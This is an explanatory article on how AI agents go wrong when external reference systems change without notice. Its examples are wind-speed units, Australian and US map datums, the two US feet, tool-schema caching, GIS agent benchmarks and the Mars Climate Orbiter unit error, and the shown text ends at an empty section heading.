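# Silent changes in the reference systems that AI agents depend on

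## What a reference system is and when a change to it is silent

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software so that it can look things up and act as well as write text. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether a harbour crane may work. It requests the wind speed from a weather service, gets back 12.5, compares that with the crane's limit of 20 knots and clears the crane. Last month this was correct, because the service reported knots. On the first of this month the company behind the service switched to metres per second, and 12.5 metres per second is about 24.3 knots, so the crane should not be working. Nothing in the exchange looks odd, because the request goes through, the reply has its usual form, and 12.5 is an ordinary wind speed in either unit.

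The unit is a reference system, an external convention or body of rules that fixes what a number, a call to a piece of software or a statement means. Other examples are map datums (the frames from which coordinates and heights are measured), software versions, the interfaces of web services, and statutes. Someone other than the agent controls each of these. The agent's belief that the service reports knots has become a stale assumption, meaning a belief about a reference system that was once correct and no longer is. The agent should have used the governing version, which is the one that applies to the case at hand. The governing version is not always the newest. For this morning's wind it is the new unit, but for other cases it can be the old one.

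Some changes do no damage. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a paper on maintaining agents' saved procedures, argues that whether a change does damage depends on the role the value plays in the procedure. An agent that only checked whether the wind speed had doubled since dawn would get the right answer in knots or in metres per second, provided the unit didn't change between the two readings.

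### Agents, tools and harnesses

The model inside an agent only produces output; it cannot run anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the division of labour: the model writes a structured request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The code around the model is the harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the whole arrangement to a sum, language model plus harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the tack that ties a draught horse to its cart, and requires four things of a harness: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; an interface to tools; some management of the context, which is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment; and controls that do not rely on the model's obedience. (The same word also names the software that runs benchmark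 tests on models, which is a different thing.)

In the crane example, the harness sends the model the morning's task and a description of the wind tool. The model writes a request for that tool with the name of the harbour. The harness calls the weather service, receives 12.5 and adds it to the context. The model then either requests another tool or writes its decision, which ends the loop.

The description that the harness sends is the tool schema, a machine-readable statement of a tool's name, its parameters and their types. A schema can also specify the form of the reply, but may leave some of the reply's meaning to prose. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a public standard for connecting models to outside software, gives the example of a weather tool. Its schema declares the temperature to be a "number" and states the unit only in a free-text note beside it, "Temperature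 in celsius". The standard advises the receiving software to check each reply against the schema. If the tool's owner switched to Fahrenheit, the same temperature would be returned as 72.5 instead of 22.5, and either number would pass the check.

Anthropic's guide adds that the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. So unless the harness supplies something extra, the model can detect a changed unit only from a revised schema or a result that looks different.

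### Silent to the agent, and perhaps to nobody else

A change is silent when nothing in the agent's prompt, schemas, data or replies marks it, even if the change was widely publicized. The weather company may have announced its switch a year ahead and written to every customer, but the letter may sit in a mailbox that the harness never checks. New statutes and new map datums can be public for years before they take effect. An agent with a search tool could find the announcement in seconds, but it has no particular reason to search.

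In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant agent in daily use, Wu (2026) borrows the term "differential observability" for this from work on cloud computing. A fault affects the application, but the observer responsible for noticing it sees nothing wrong. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a file it needed and ran for five days in a fallback mode, without its usual filtering. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log entry. Wu's observer is usually a human operator, whereas with a silent change the observer that matters is the agent, and the people around it may know all about the new unit.

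The opposite of a silent change is a loud failure, which shows up as an error message, a rejected call or a missing tool. The Model Context Protocol defines two kinds of error. The first covers faults in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The second covers faults in carrying out the request, and its message can help the model try again. The standard's example is a travel tool that rejects a departure date because the date must be in the future. Loud failures delay the agent but give it information it can use, provided the harness passes the error to the model. Under the standard, the software on the agent's side should pass on the second kind of error, but passing on the first is optional.

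Whoever makes a change can often choose whether it is loud or silent. mcpkit's *List TTL Migration*, a guide for users of a code library that implements the same protocol, describes a real case very close to the crane. In May 2026, while a proposed addition to the protocol was still under review, its author changed a caching time from whole seconds to whole milliseconds. The library already had a function for the older draft, and a user who wanted one minute wrote `WithListTTL(60)`. If the developers had kept the name and changed the unit, that line would have come to mean 60 milliseconds, a thousandth of the intended time, and every program containing it would still have built and run. Instead, they deleted the function and introduced one with a different name. Old programs that call the deleted function now fail to compile, so their owners find out before anything runs. The weather company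 could likewise have retired the field `wind_speed` and started one called `wind_speed_mps`. A legislature has no comparable way to affect the software of people who rely on its statutes.

### Four places where an assumption can sit

An assumption such as "this service reports knots" can be stored in an agent's weights, its memory, its context or code it has written. Correcting it in one of these places may not correct it in the others.

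**The model's weights** are the numbers set by training, and they hold whatever the model can answer without looking anything up. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, roughly indicates their age. A single date can make the model's knowledge look somewhat more current than it is. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates a "reliable" cutoff, up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from the cutoff of the training data as a whole. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, collects such dates from several developers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two dates are February and July 2025. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google gives March 2026 in general and January 2025 for some domains. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a stated cutoff of 30 April, so going by that cutoff the model was four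 months behind at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it.

The weights can be updated only by further training. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) points out that this makes each new fact expensive to add, and that old facts are hard to locate in the weights. When a user corrects the agent, the correction changes the context of that conversation but not the weights. Even a model with a training cutoff later than the change may still use the old convention, because text written under that convention stays in circulation and there may well be more of it than text about the new one.

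**Memory and saved procedures.** Many harnesses let an agent keep facts, records of earlier calls, and skills between sessions. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure with conditions for when to use it and when to stop. A tool, by contrast, is a single operation with a fixed interface, and a plan usually serves one session. The agent may rewrite this saved material, a person may maintain it, or the harness may delete it after a set number of days. Deletion by age ignores whether the service a note describes has changed, so it removes correct notes along with wrong ones and keeps a wrong note until it expires. Replacing the model does not help, because the new model reads the old model's notes. An error can prompt a repair, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which covers skills tied to particular software releases, observes that a skill that has gone stale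 silently may leave no error log.

**Documents and tool descriptions in the context.** This looks like the safest place because the harness can fetch a new copy at any time, though a copy can still be out of date when the agent uses it. The caching time from the mcpkit episode is meant to limit how long the harness reuses a copy. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed the rule that the protocol adopted, under which a server attaches to its list of tools the number of milliseconds for which a copy counts as fresh; 300,000 means five minutes. A server can also send a message when the list changes. Even with both measures, the owner may change the list before the time runs out, and the agent's software may keep using an old copy if it cannot reach the server for a new one.

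The larger gap is that the description itself can be out of date. If the weather company changes the unit but not the description, fetching the description again returns the same wrong text. The change message is about the list of tools, so a server has no reason to send one when the list stays the same but the numbers the tools return change meaning.

**Code the agent has written** can keep running every morning with no model involved. The line `if wind < 20: clear_crane()` assumes the wind speed is in knots but doesn't state the unit. A newer model, a corrected note or an accurate tool description doesn't change that line; someone has to edit the file. The script's tests may also keep passing. In Wu's five-day incident, the tests passed throughout because their author had laid out the test files on the same wrong assumption as the code.

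These places are also updated at different rates. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that harness code changes much more often than models are retrained, and that a harness update can alter which tools an agent has while the model stays the same. One agent can therefore hold contradictory versions of the same fact. A month after the switch, the crane agent might have a revised schema that gives metres per second, a saved note that gives knots, and a script that compares the number with 20 without checking its unit. If the script makes the decision, the correct schema has no effect on the crane.

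### Change, disagreement and the older version

So far, the trouble has come from a change that made a correct assumption wrong from a certain date. Every clearance from before that date still stands. Two other situations can produce the same wrong number, and they need different repairs.

In one of them, the two sides never agreed. McCaffrey's proposal lists the units that existing systems use for caching times. HTTP, the protocol of the web, and DNS, the system that turns site names into addresses, use whole seconds, while the Model Context Protocol uses milliseconds. A programmer used to the web who enters 60 there to mean one minute is wrong from the first day, and there is no change notice to find. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. An agent asks a catalogue service how many samples meet two conditions,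 but the service's documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, and the service ignores that filter and counts everything that meets the other condition. The paper calls this reply a silent API failure (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). The agent's belief about the filter is not stale by the definition above, because it may never have been true. Comparing today's count with last month's would not reveal the error, because last month's was wrong in the same way.

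In the other situation, the older version is still the right one. Suppose the harbour's insurer asks whether the crane worked in unsafe wind last month. The log for the 20th reads 12.5, which means 12.5 knots because the service still reported knots that day. An agent that has learned of the switch and applies it to every record will read this as 24.3 knots and report a breach that never happened. Legal questions often need the older version too, since the law in force at the time of an event may govern it even after an amendment. So does backtesting, in which an analyst works out how a trading strategy would have done on past dates. For questions about US economic indicators, Li and colleagues use the historical version of the data that was available by the end of the month in question. A later revision may be more accurate, but it is the wrong figure for a backtest because no trader had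 it at the time. On such questions, a model with more recent knowledge can do worse than one without it, if it uses later facts to judge an earlier date.

Sometimes the case does not contain enough information to determine which version applies. An undated log entry from around the time of the switch, for example, could be in either unit. The agent should then abstain, which means declining to give an answer it cannot verify. In one form of Li and colleagues' test, the model may reply "IDK" when it lacks the information to choose an option, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes a test of factual knowledge that marks declined answers separately from wrong ones. In the crane example, the agent would abstain by giving a person the entry, both possible readings (12.5 knots and 24.3 knots) and the reason for the doubt. An agent that does not know about the switch will answer 12.5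 knots because it has no reason to doubt the unit.

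## Map datums that shift coordinates by metres

A latitude and longitude identify a place only together with a datum, which sets the origin, orientation and shape of the model Earth they are measured against. A new datum gives every fence post new coordinates, even if the post hasn't moved.

The tectonic plate under Australia carries the whole country about 7 cm a year to the north-east, relative to the Earth's centre. Satellite positioning works from that centre, so a mapping agency must either let all its coordinates change continuously or freeze them as they stood on a certain date, called the epoch. Australia's two most recent national datums freeze them. A briefing from REROC (2021), a group of councils in New South Wales, gives the epochs as the start of 1994 for the older datum, GDA94, and the start of 2020 for its successor, GDA2020. At 7 cm a year, the country moves 1.82 m in the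 26 years between them. *WGS 84 and misaligned spatial data in Australia* (2022), an information sheet from DCS Spatial Services, the state's mapping agency, puts the difference at about 1.8 m, with the GDA2020 coordinates to the north-east.

Software converts coordinates between datums with a transformation. For positions measured from the Earth's centre along three axes, the usual form is

X′ = T + (1 + s)·R·X

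where X is the old position, T a shift along the three axes, R a small rotation about them and s a change of scale. That makes seven parameters. A fourteen-parameter version adds a yearly rate of change to each, which lets it follow a moving plate. Old survey networks also contain local distortions that no single formula removes, and for those an agency can publish a grid of corrections. A null transformation sets T and s to zero and leaves out the rotation, so X′ = X. It changes the name of the datum attached to the coordinates and leaves the coordinates alone.

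### Australia's two links to WGS 84

Mapping programs look up transformations by number in the EPSG dataset, a registry of datums, projections and the relations between them. Code 8048 is a seven-parameter transformation from GDA94 to GDA2020 with a stated accuracy of 1 cm, and anyone who uses it gets the correct coordinates.

The trouble comes from a third datum, WGS 84, which GPS uses and which web maps adopted as their common frame because it covers the whole world. WGS 84 is a collection of at least six versions from different years, and DCS Spatial Services gives it a nominal accuracy of only 2 m. ICSM's *ADVICE TO JURISDICTIONS REGARDING WEB MAPPING AND THE USE OF WGS 84* (2020), written for Australia's state governments, explains that in 1994 people considered GDA94 and WGS 84 equivalent, so the registry joined them with a null transformation, code 1150. When GDA2020 came out in 2017,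 the registry gave it a null transformation to WGS 84 as well, code 8450. The registry lists both transformations with an accuracy of 3 m.

For example, a city might have surveyed a water valve in GDA94 at 1000.0 m east and 2000.0 m north of some origin (real files often hold degrees, but metres are easier to read). If the shift at this spot is 1.0 m east and 1.5 m north, or 1.8 m in a straight line, the same valve is at 1001.0, 2001.5 in GDA2020. An agent has to put the city's old GDA94 file of valves and a contractor's new GDA2020 survey of the same valves on one web map.

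Code 1150 converts the valve's position in the old file to 1000.0, 2000.0 in WGS 84, and code 8450 converts its position in the new file to 1001.0, 2001.5. Both layers are now labelled WGS 84, so if the agent runs the usual check in GeoPandas, a Python library for map data, `old.crs == new.crs` returns `True`. That result indicates that the layers share a frame and need no further conversion, but the map shows the same valve at two points 1.8 m apart.

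The opposite error is worse, because the map looks right. Suppose the contractor also recorded a gas pipe at 1000.0, 2000.0 in GDA2020. The pipe actually passes 1.8 m south-west of the valve, but the two null transformations give both the same WGS 84 coordinates, so an agent that asks for the distance between them gets exactly zero.

A round-trip conversion doesn't reveal the problem either. Converting the valve's coordinates from GDA94 to WGS 84 and back returns exactly the original numbers, because neither step changes them. Converting from GDA94 to GDA2020 through WGS 84, with a null transformation at each step, also leaves the coordinates at 1000.0, 2000.0 but labels them GDA2020, so they are wrong by the full 1.8 m.

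The registry is still correct. A gap that began at zero in 1994 and grew by 7 cm a year would reach 3 m in about 2037, so code 1150 is still within its stated accuracy. But people also assumed that GDA94 and WGS 84 were the same thing, and that stronger assumption is out of date. According to DCS Spatial Services, it once worked because agencies relabelled their precise GDA94 data as WGS 84, people aligned new data to existing data, and GPS readings were too rough to show the difference. Because the layers matched, WGS 84 seemed more precise than it ever was, which became clear with GDA2020.

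### What the registry added in January 2021

The null transformations gave users no way to state which Australian datum they wanted WGS 84 to match. In January 2021 the registry published four new codes that do this, each of which joins a real transformation to a null one. Code 9688, for example, first takes GDA94 coordinates to GDA2020 with the seven parameters of code 8048 and then applies the null link 8450. Code 9690 handles the opposite preference, in which WGS 84 stands for GDA94. Codes 9689 and 9691 do the same two jobs with a correction grid in place of the seven parameters. For the valve, the results are:

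| EPSG code | Path of the data | Valve's position in "WGS 84" |
|---|---|---|
| 1150 | GDA94, null, WGS 84 | 1000.0, 2000.0 |
| 8450 | GDA2020, null, WGS 84 | 1001.0, 2001.5 |
| 9688 | GDA94, GDA2020, null, WGS 84 | 1001.0, 2001.5 |
| 9690, run backwards | GDA2020, GDA94, null, WGS 84 | 1000.0, 2000.0 |

A publisher who sends new data through code 8450 and old data through code 9688 gets coordinates that match. Esri, the maker of the widely used ArcGIS software, told its Australian users that with these codes they could move to GDA2020 and the occasional old dataset would still line up on the web.

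That works as long as everyone picks the same meaning for WGS 84. If one council uses 9688 and its neighbour uses 9690, both have followed the 2021 update, but their layers are still 1.8 m apart. Stated accuracy doesn't help in choosing, because all six links to WGS 84 are listed at 3 m. The null codes also remain in the registry, so a script that names code 1150 will keep using it. A program whose copy of the registry predates 2021 has only the null codes, unless someone builds the two-step conversion by hand.

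Files already labelled "WGS 84" are harder still to handle, because the new codes only help someone who knows where the data came from. If the publisher did not record whether the coordinates began as GDA94 or GDA2020, nobody can tell from the file alone. DCS Spatial Services advises people to request data in GDA94 or GDA2020 wherever a service offers them, and to expect misalignment when they combine WGS 84 data from different publishers. The *NSW GDA2020 AGRS Policy* requires anyone who supplies DCS Spatial Services with data labelled WGS 84 to state which datum the data align with. An agent that reads only a file's EPSG code will miss this statement even when it exists.

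Australia met this problem early because its plate moves fast, but the registry also uses a null link to connect NAD 83, the North American datum, to WGS 84, under code 1188 (Shorter, 2019).

### The United States replaces NAD 83 and NAVD 88

NAD 83 is the official frame for latitude and longitude in the United States, and NAVD 88 is the official datum for heights in most of the country. The National Geodetic Survey, the federal agency that maintains them, is about to replace both. Four frames, one for each of four tectonic plates, will replace NAD 83, and the frame for most of the country is NATRF2022. A single height datum, NAPGD2022, will replace NAVD 88. The agency's *New Datums Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that the "2022" in these names has no scientific meaning. The frames' epoch is 2020.00 and they do not take effect in 2022, so an agent that infers either date from the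 names will be wrong.

According to an Iowa Department of Transportation fact sheet for map users, the change will shift positions across the country horizontally by about 0.5 to 4 m and elevations by up to about 2 m in either direction. In the continental states, the horizontal shift will be within about 2 m.

Unlike Australia's, the horizontal shift comes mostly from correcting where the old datum, NAD 83, placed the centre of the Earth. NAD 83 misses the true centre of mass by about 2.24 m, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *NSRS2022* (2026). The new frames also model plate motion, which NAD 83 does not. GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* calculates the effect for a station in Columbia, South Carolina. The station moves about 14 mm a year in a global frame, or 10 cm between 2020 and 2027, but only 1.2 cm in NATRF2022, which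 rotates with the plate. Neighbouring points differ by less than 3 mm, though the differences grow towards the coast of Washington State, where plates meet.

Heights change because the measurement method changes. Surveyors built NAVD 88 by levelling, which carries height differences over the ground from one mark to the next. The new system starts from satellite measurements. A satellite receiver measures height above the ellipsoid, a smooth model of the Earth, and software subtracts the height of the geoid, a surface defined by gravity that lies close to sea level. Each geoid model belongs with particular datums. The current model, GEOID18, turns NAD 83 heights into NAVD 88 elevations, and GPS World warns that it does not work with heights in NATRF2022. Software can still subtract it from those heights, and the result will look like an elevation. The same mistake is possible in Australia,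 even though its official levelled heights did not change, since REROC pairs GDA94 with the geoid model AUSGeoid09 and GDA2020 with AUSGeoid2020.

The new system will also give a single survey mark several correct positions. The National Geodetic Survey plans to publish coordinates for the date of each survey and, separately, coordinates adjusted to a common epoch. A mark's coordinates will therefore be ambiguous if an agent saves them without the frame and date.

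### Announced for years, and still not in force

The most prominent date on the agency's pages, 13 January 2027, is the last day on which surveyors can submit projects that create or update official reference points in the current system. It is easy to mistake for the day the new system begins. The old datums will remain official for some time after that date, although nobody will be able to add to their reference points.

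The release is partly complete. In May 2026 the agency declared the definitions of the new frames, the height datum and the new state coordinate zones stable enough for planning, and it now marks them "Finalized". The new state coordinates also use a slightly different foot. NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System* reports that the conversion tool, the positioning service and the data portal entered public testing on 15 September 2026, and that users are advised not to rely on them for operational or official work. According to the National Geodetic Survey's *BETA Products*, the test will run until at least March 2027. A federal committee must then vote to adopt the system, after which the agency expects to take several months to move everything to its official website. In December 2026, NAD 83 and NAVD 88 are therefore still the governing datums, and an agent that switches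 to NATRF2022 because it is newer is also making a mistake.

An agent that searches for the starting date will find several. A letter from Iowa DOT to users of its positioning network gives February 2026 as the date of the committee's vote. The National Geodetic Survey's FAQ still says the vote is likely in mid-2026. GPS World expects adoption in the first quarter of 2027, while Iowa DOT's fact sheet says the second quarter at the earliest. The first quarter looks too soon, because testing is open until at least March and the vote comes after that. The documents with earlier dates are still online, and each looks authoritative on its own.

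The two systems will coexist for years after adoption. Federal civilian agencies have five years to change over. xyHt's *Brave New Coordinates*, an article for surveyors, predicts that most of the risk will come from projects that mix old and new data, and warns that software will select a frame if the user doesn't choose one.

### Iowa's correction network

An ordinary GPS position is off by metres. Surveyors and drone operators improve it with corrections from fixed stations whose positions are known precisely. Iowa DOT runs 83 of these stations as the Iowa Real-Time Network. A user's receiver connects to a named data stream, or mount point, and combines the corrections with its own satellite signals. The position it calculates is in the stations' reference frame, so if the network changes its stations' coordinates, every user's positions change too.

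Iowa DOT says in its letter that the network always follows the official national system and will therefore move to NATRF2022. The old and new frames will have separate mount points, but the letter sets no date for the end of the NAD 83 stream. Iowa DOT refers most software questions to the vendors, and specifically directs questions about drones that work in WGS 84 to their support staff. The fact sheet adds that the network will produce NATRF2022 coordinates automatically after the transition, and that benchmarks set under the old datums will no longer match unless users transform them.

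What users notice depends on how the streams are named. If NAD 83 keeps the present name and the new frame gets a new one, positions stay the same until someone changes a setting, and when the old stream closes, the connection visibly fails. If the new frame takes over the present name, the receiver connects as before but the positions shift. mcpkit's developers faced the same choice when they retired a function name so that old code could not run with a new unit.

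The network sends its letter about the datum change to account holders, so an agent that uses their data may not see it. Suppose an agent receives a monthly drone survey of a river's banks and reports erosion. Each point in the file has a latitude, longitude, height and time, but no field for the reference frame. One month the survey firm, following the letter, switches its drones to the new correction stream. If this shifts coordinates by a metre across the river, the agent finds that one bank has lost a metre since last month and the other has gained a metre, although the river hasn't moved and the file format hasn't changed. The matching change on the opposite bank is a clue, but only for someone who already suspects the datum. Measuring a mark with known coordinates on each flight would show whether the datum had changed.

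Some drone users heard of the change because a network user copied the Iowa letter into *New GPS datum default will shift positions*, a thread on the forum of the drone autopilot ArduPilot. An agent whose only input is the survey file cannot receive such a notice.

### Where a metre matters

For many tasks, the datum shift makes no difference. Geoscape's *Coordinate Reference Systems and GDA2020*, from an Australian supplier of location data, puts the accuracy of ordinary GPS-enabled devices at 5 to 10 m, so a shift of 1.8 m is well within their normal error. An agent that finds the nearest hospital or looks up the weather for a suburb can ignore the datum. Distances and areas within a single layer also barely change, because all the points move together.

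The shift causes errors when an agent combines layers that use different datums, and the errors are more common when the areas on the map are smaller. Suppose an agent assigns points in one datum to square cells in the other, with the same offsets as before, 1.0 m and 1.5 m. If the points are evenly spread, 0.25% of them land in the wrong cell when the cells are 1 km wide, and 12% do when the cells are building plots 20 m wide. A count of trees per district will be nearly right, but a list of who owns each tree will be wrong for about one tree in eight.

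Precise work near buried pipes, property boundaries and construction layouts is sensitive to datum changes for the same reason. So is any task that compares positions recorded on two dates, as in the riverbank example, because a change of datum between those dates looks like a physical change.

Even small shifts in height can matter, because flood decisions depend on thresholds. In South Carolina, according to GPS World, elevations in the new system will be about 0.8 to 1.3 feet lower than in NAVD 88. Suppose a house's floor is at 12.0 feet in NAVD 88, one foot above the mapped flood level of 11.0 feet. If elevations there are 1.1 feet lower in the new datum, the same floor is at 10.9 feet. An agent that compares this with the old flood level will report that the house floods. If it also converts the flood level, to 9.9 feet, it will find that the floor is still one foot above it.

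### What the map-agent benchmarks test

Researchers have tested agents on geographic information systems (GIS), the software for storing and analysing map data. The agents often got reference systems wrong, although most of the measured errors were much larger than 1.8 m.

In *GISclaw*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes and runs Python code for map analysis. They tested it on 50 expert-designed tasks with six models in two arrangements, running each combination three times, for 1,800 runs. With GPT-5.4 in the simpler arrangement, the agent completed every task in every run, but its outputs averaged only 0.56 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the scoring was strict about details such as missing legends. One task concerned flooding on subsiding land, with data in the Dutch national grid (EPSG:28992), which uses metres. Several models instead wrote EPSG:4326,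 the code for WGS 84 in degrees, into their programs. The layers then failed to overlay, producing nearly blank maps and no error message, even though the agent's instructions required it to print each file's reference system before any analysis.

A person who opens a nearly blank map can at least see that something is wrong. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) aims to catch such mistakes without a person by attaching a machine-checkable contract to each task. The contract lists the input files and their reference systems, the operations a correct program needs, the shortcuts it must avoid and the limits on its results. A checker inspects the program before it runs, examines the output afterwards and sends any violations back to the model for a limited number of repairs. The method was tested on 7,079 tasks built from map data for 15 areas around Boston. DeepSeek-V4 wrote programs that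 ran and broke no rule in 47.6% of cases without the contracts and 77.5% with them. For Kimi-K2.5, the shares were 57.7% and 81.5%.

Without the contracts, 90.9% of DeepSeek-V4's programs ran, but nearly half of those broke at least one geographic rule. These starting figures are better evidence about silent errors than the gains are, because the same checker guided the repairs and decided the score, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare every output with a reference solution. For datums, the contract's main rule is that a program must not measure distances in degrees. A GDA94 layer and a GDA2020 layer that are both in metres would satisfy that rule but still be 1.8 m apart.

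*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the hardest of the three benchmarks, does compare outputs with a reference answer. Its 349 tasks are problems that working analysts had posted on a public forum, rebuilt with real data from six regions. Agents had 128 mapping tools and at most 50 calls per task. The best of six models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, solved 32.7%, and the average was 23.8%. The runs date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so current models may well do better. Experts had marked 244 of the tasks in advance as prone to a mismatch of coordinate systems. The models' combined success rate on these was 22.0%, which implies about 28% on the other 105. The gap is moderate, and the marked tasks may also be harder in other ways.

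Pothuri and colleagues traced only 38 of 1,381 failed runs to a missing or faulty reprojection. That is probably an undercount, since they worked largely from the sequence of tool names, and in 195 failed runs that sequence looked complete and didn't reveal the cause. When asked to turn a Dutch land-cover image into polygons in the national grid, Claude-4.6-Opus made a single call, got no error and delivered polygons in degrees. None of the six models solved this task.

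None of the three benchmarks tests a change of datum over time. Each keeps its data and its reference answers or rules fixed, so the mismatch is within the task, usually between two files or between a file and the required output. An agent can often find it by reading the labels. Reading the labels would not help in the Australian case, where they agree, or in the riverbank case, where there are none.

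GISAgentBench might not detect an error of 1.8 m. Its default tolerance is 0.01% of the correct value. For a distance of 400 m between two layers, that is 4 cm, which is strict enough to catch the error. But some tasks require the coordinates themselves, and a point in San Francisco lies about 4,180,000 m north of the equator on the grid the benchmark uses there. By the stated rule, that number could be off by 418 m and still pass. The reference answers also come from the same 128 tools that the agents use. Where those tools default to a null transformation, the answer key contains the same error, and an agent that corrected it would lose the point.

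## Units that change behind the same number

The new American coordinates will use a different foot as well as a different datum. The old foot and the new one are almost the same length, and many files label both "ft".

### Two feet

The US survey foot is 1200/3937 of a metre, or about 0.3048006 m. The international foot is exactly 0.3048 m, two parts in a million shorter.

Across a building plot 100 feet wide, the difference is 0.0002 feet, or 0.06 mm, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper. Over a mile, it is about a hundredth of a foot. But state-plane coordinates, which surveyors use for most local work, are much larger numbers because they give a point's distance east and north from the origin of a flat grid, which may be hundreds of miles away. For a point at 2,000,000 feet east, a difference of two parts per million is 4 feet.

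Suppose an agent has to convert that easting to metres. It can write either of two lines:

2,000,000 × 0.3048 = 609,600.00 m

2,000,000 × 1200/3937 = 609,601.22 m

If it picks the wrong one, the point moves by 1.22 m. Every other point in the file moves by nearly the same amount, as with a datum shift, so checking the lengths of walls and boundaries won't reveal the error.

Surveyors have made this mistake on real projects. The Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, printed several accounts when two agencies proposed to abolish the survey foot. In one, the drawing of an industrial plant gave the plant's own coordinates in international feet and the state-plane coordinates of the same points in survey feet. The designers had forced the two sets to agree at a point with an easting above 2,600,000, which put positions off by more than 5 feet, as expected from a difference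 of two parts per million. In another, a road matched its recorded distances and bearings but lay 45 feet east of its place on an aerial image. The difference between the two feet would only produce an error that large at a coordinate of about 22 million feet, so either the grid used unusually large numbers or something else had gone wrong too.

### A foot that is retired but still in use

The United States adopted the international foot in 1959. According to The American Surveyor's *U.S. survey foot = 12/39.37 meter* (2023), the national surveying agency got an exception until it readjusted its survey network. It did so in 1986, but 40 jurisdictions kept the survey foot. Slides from FGDC (2023), a federal committee on map data, show that 28 of them wrote it into law and 12 adopted it by federal notice. Six others, including Michigan, legislated for the international foot, but a commenter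 in Michigan complained that some federal agencies still reported the state's coordinates in survey feet.

The two agencies, NIST (the national measurement institute) and NOAA (the parent of the National Geodetic Survey), retired the survey foot on 31 December 2022. They had chosen that date to match the new coordinate system, then due in 2022, and they kept it when the system was delayed. The survey foot has therefore been officially obsolete for nearly four years, but the National Geodetic Survey still supports it for the existing state-plane coordinates. An agent that relies only on the retirement date will convert a state-plane file from 2024 at 0.3048 meters per foot and may put everything in it 4 feet off. For these coordinates, which foot applies depends on the coordinate system and the state, not on the date of the file.

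Since the retirement, "ft" has meant the international foot by default, and the agencies recommend "sft" and "ift" wherever someone might confuse the two units. In older files, "ft" still means whichever foot it meant when the file was written.

The new state coordinate systems change the frame and the unit together. North Carolina Geodetic Survey's *NOAA Published Federal Register Notice Announcing the Timeline and Process* lists new datums, a new state grid and the international foot. According to the Federal Register, the agencies combined the changes because the new foot causes the most trouble where coordinates are large, and those coordinates have to change anyway. The new system will support only the international foot, so users will know from its name which foot applies. If the agencies had changed the unit alone, the same system name would have covered two sets of coordinates 4 feet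 apart. Six states switched feet this way in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those that have reported back say the switch went smoothly, although surveyors from other states kept using the wrong foot there.

The drawback is that an error in one half of the conversion can be mistaken for an error in the other. In the continental states, the datum shift is up to about 2 m, and a missed unit conversion at 2,000,000 feet causes an error of 1.2 m. The unit error grows with distance from the grid's origin, but only by 0.3 feet across a county 30 miles wide, so it looks constant there, much like a datum shift, which is nearly constant over a small area. Old and new coordinates can be mixed even before the new system is official, because the test version of the government's positioning service already returns coordinates in the new state grids, according to NOAA's *Road to Modernization*.

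### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Much larger unit errors can also go unexplained for months. On 23 September 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of a unit error that made values wrong by a factor of 4.45.

The Mars Climate Orbiter steadied itself with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually sped them up, and small thrusters fired from time to time to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A program on the ground calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program used pound-force seconds, although the file's specification required newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software read a firing of 10 pound-force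 seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter came from a mismatch between teams. No unit changed during the flight, because the program had never followed the specification. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a statement from the laboratory that managed the mission, says that one team used English units while the other used metric. The loss still resembles a silent change in that the navigation software accepted a well-formed number in the wrong unit.

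At first, formatting errors made the file unusable, and for four months the navigators worked out the effect of the thruster firings from emails about their timing. Within a week of receiving a usable file in April 1999, they could see that it understated the effect of the firings, but they couldn't tell why. They tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had dropped a planned daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the effect of the sunlight, and nobody had told the navigators.

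The spacecraft's own computer calculated the velocity changes correctly, in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem. Dividing the onboard values by the ones derived from the file should have given about 4.45 every time, a number many engineers would recognise. The navigators pursued the discrepancy by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

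The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above the surface. During the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive at 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had completed the analysis and tests for one, and the arrival sequence already on board left no time for it. On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The unit error was discovered two days later, and the estimate with the right units was 57 km.

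In a later safety summary, NASA (2009) attributed the loss to testing that failed to confirm the software met its requirements. That seems fair, since a single test firing with a known impulse would have revealed the factor-of-4.45 error before launch.

### How language models handle units

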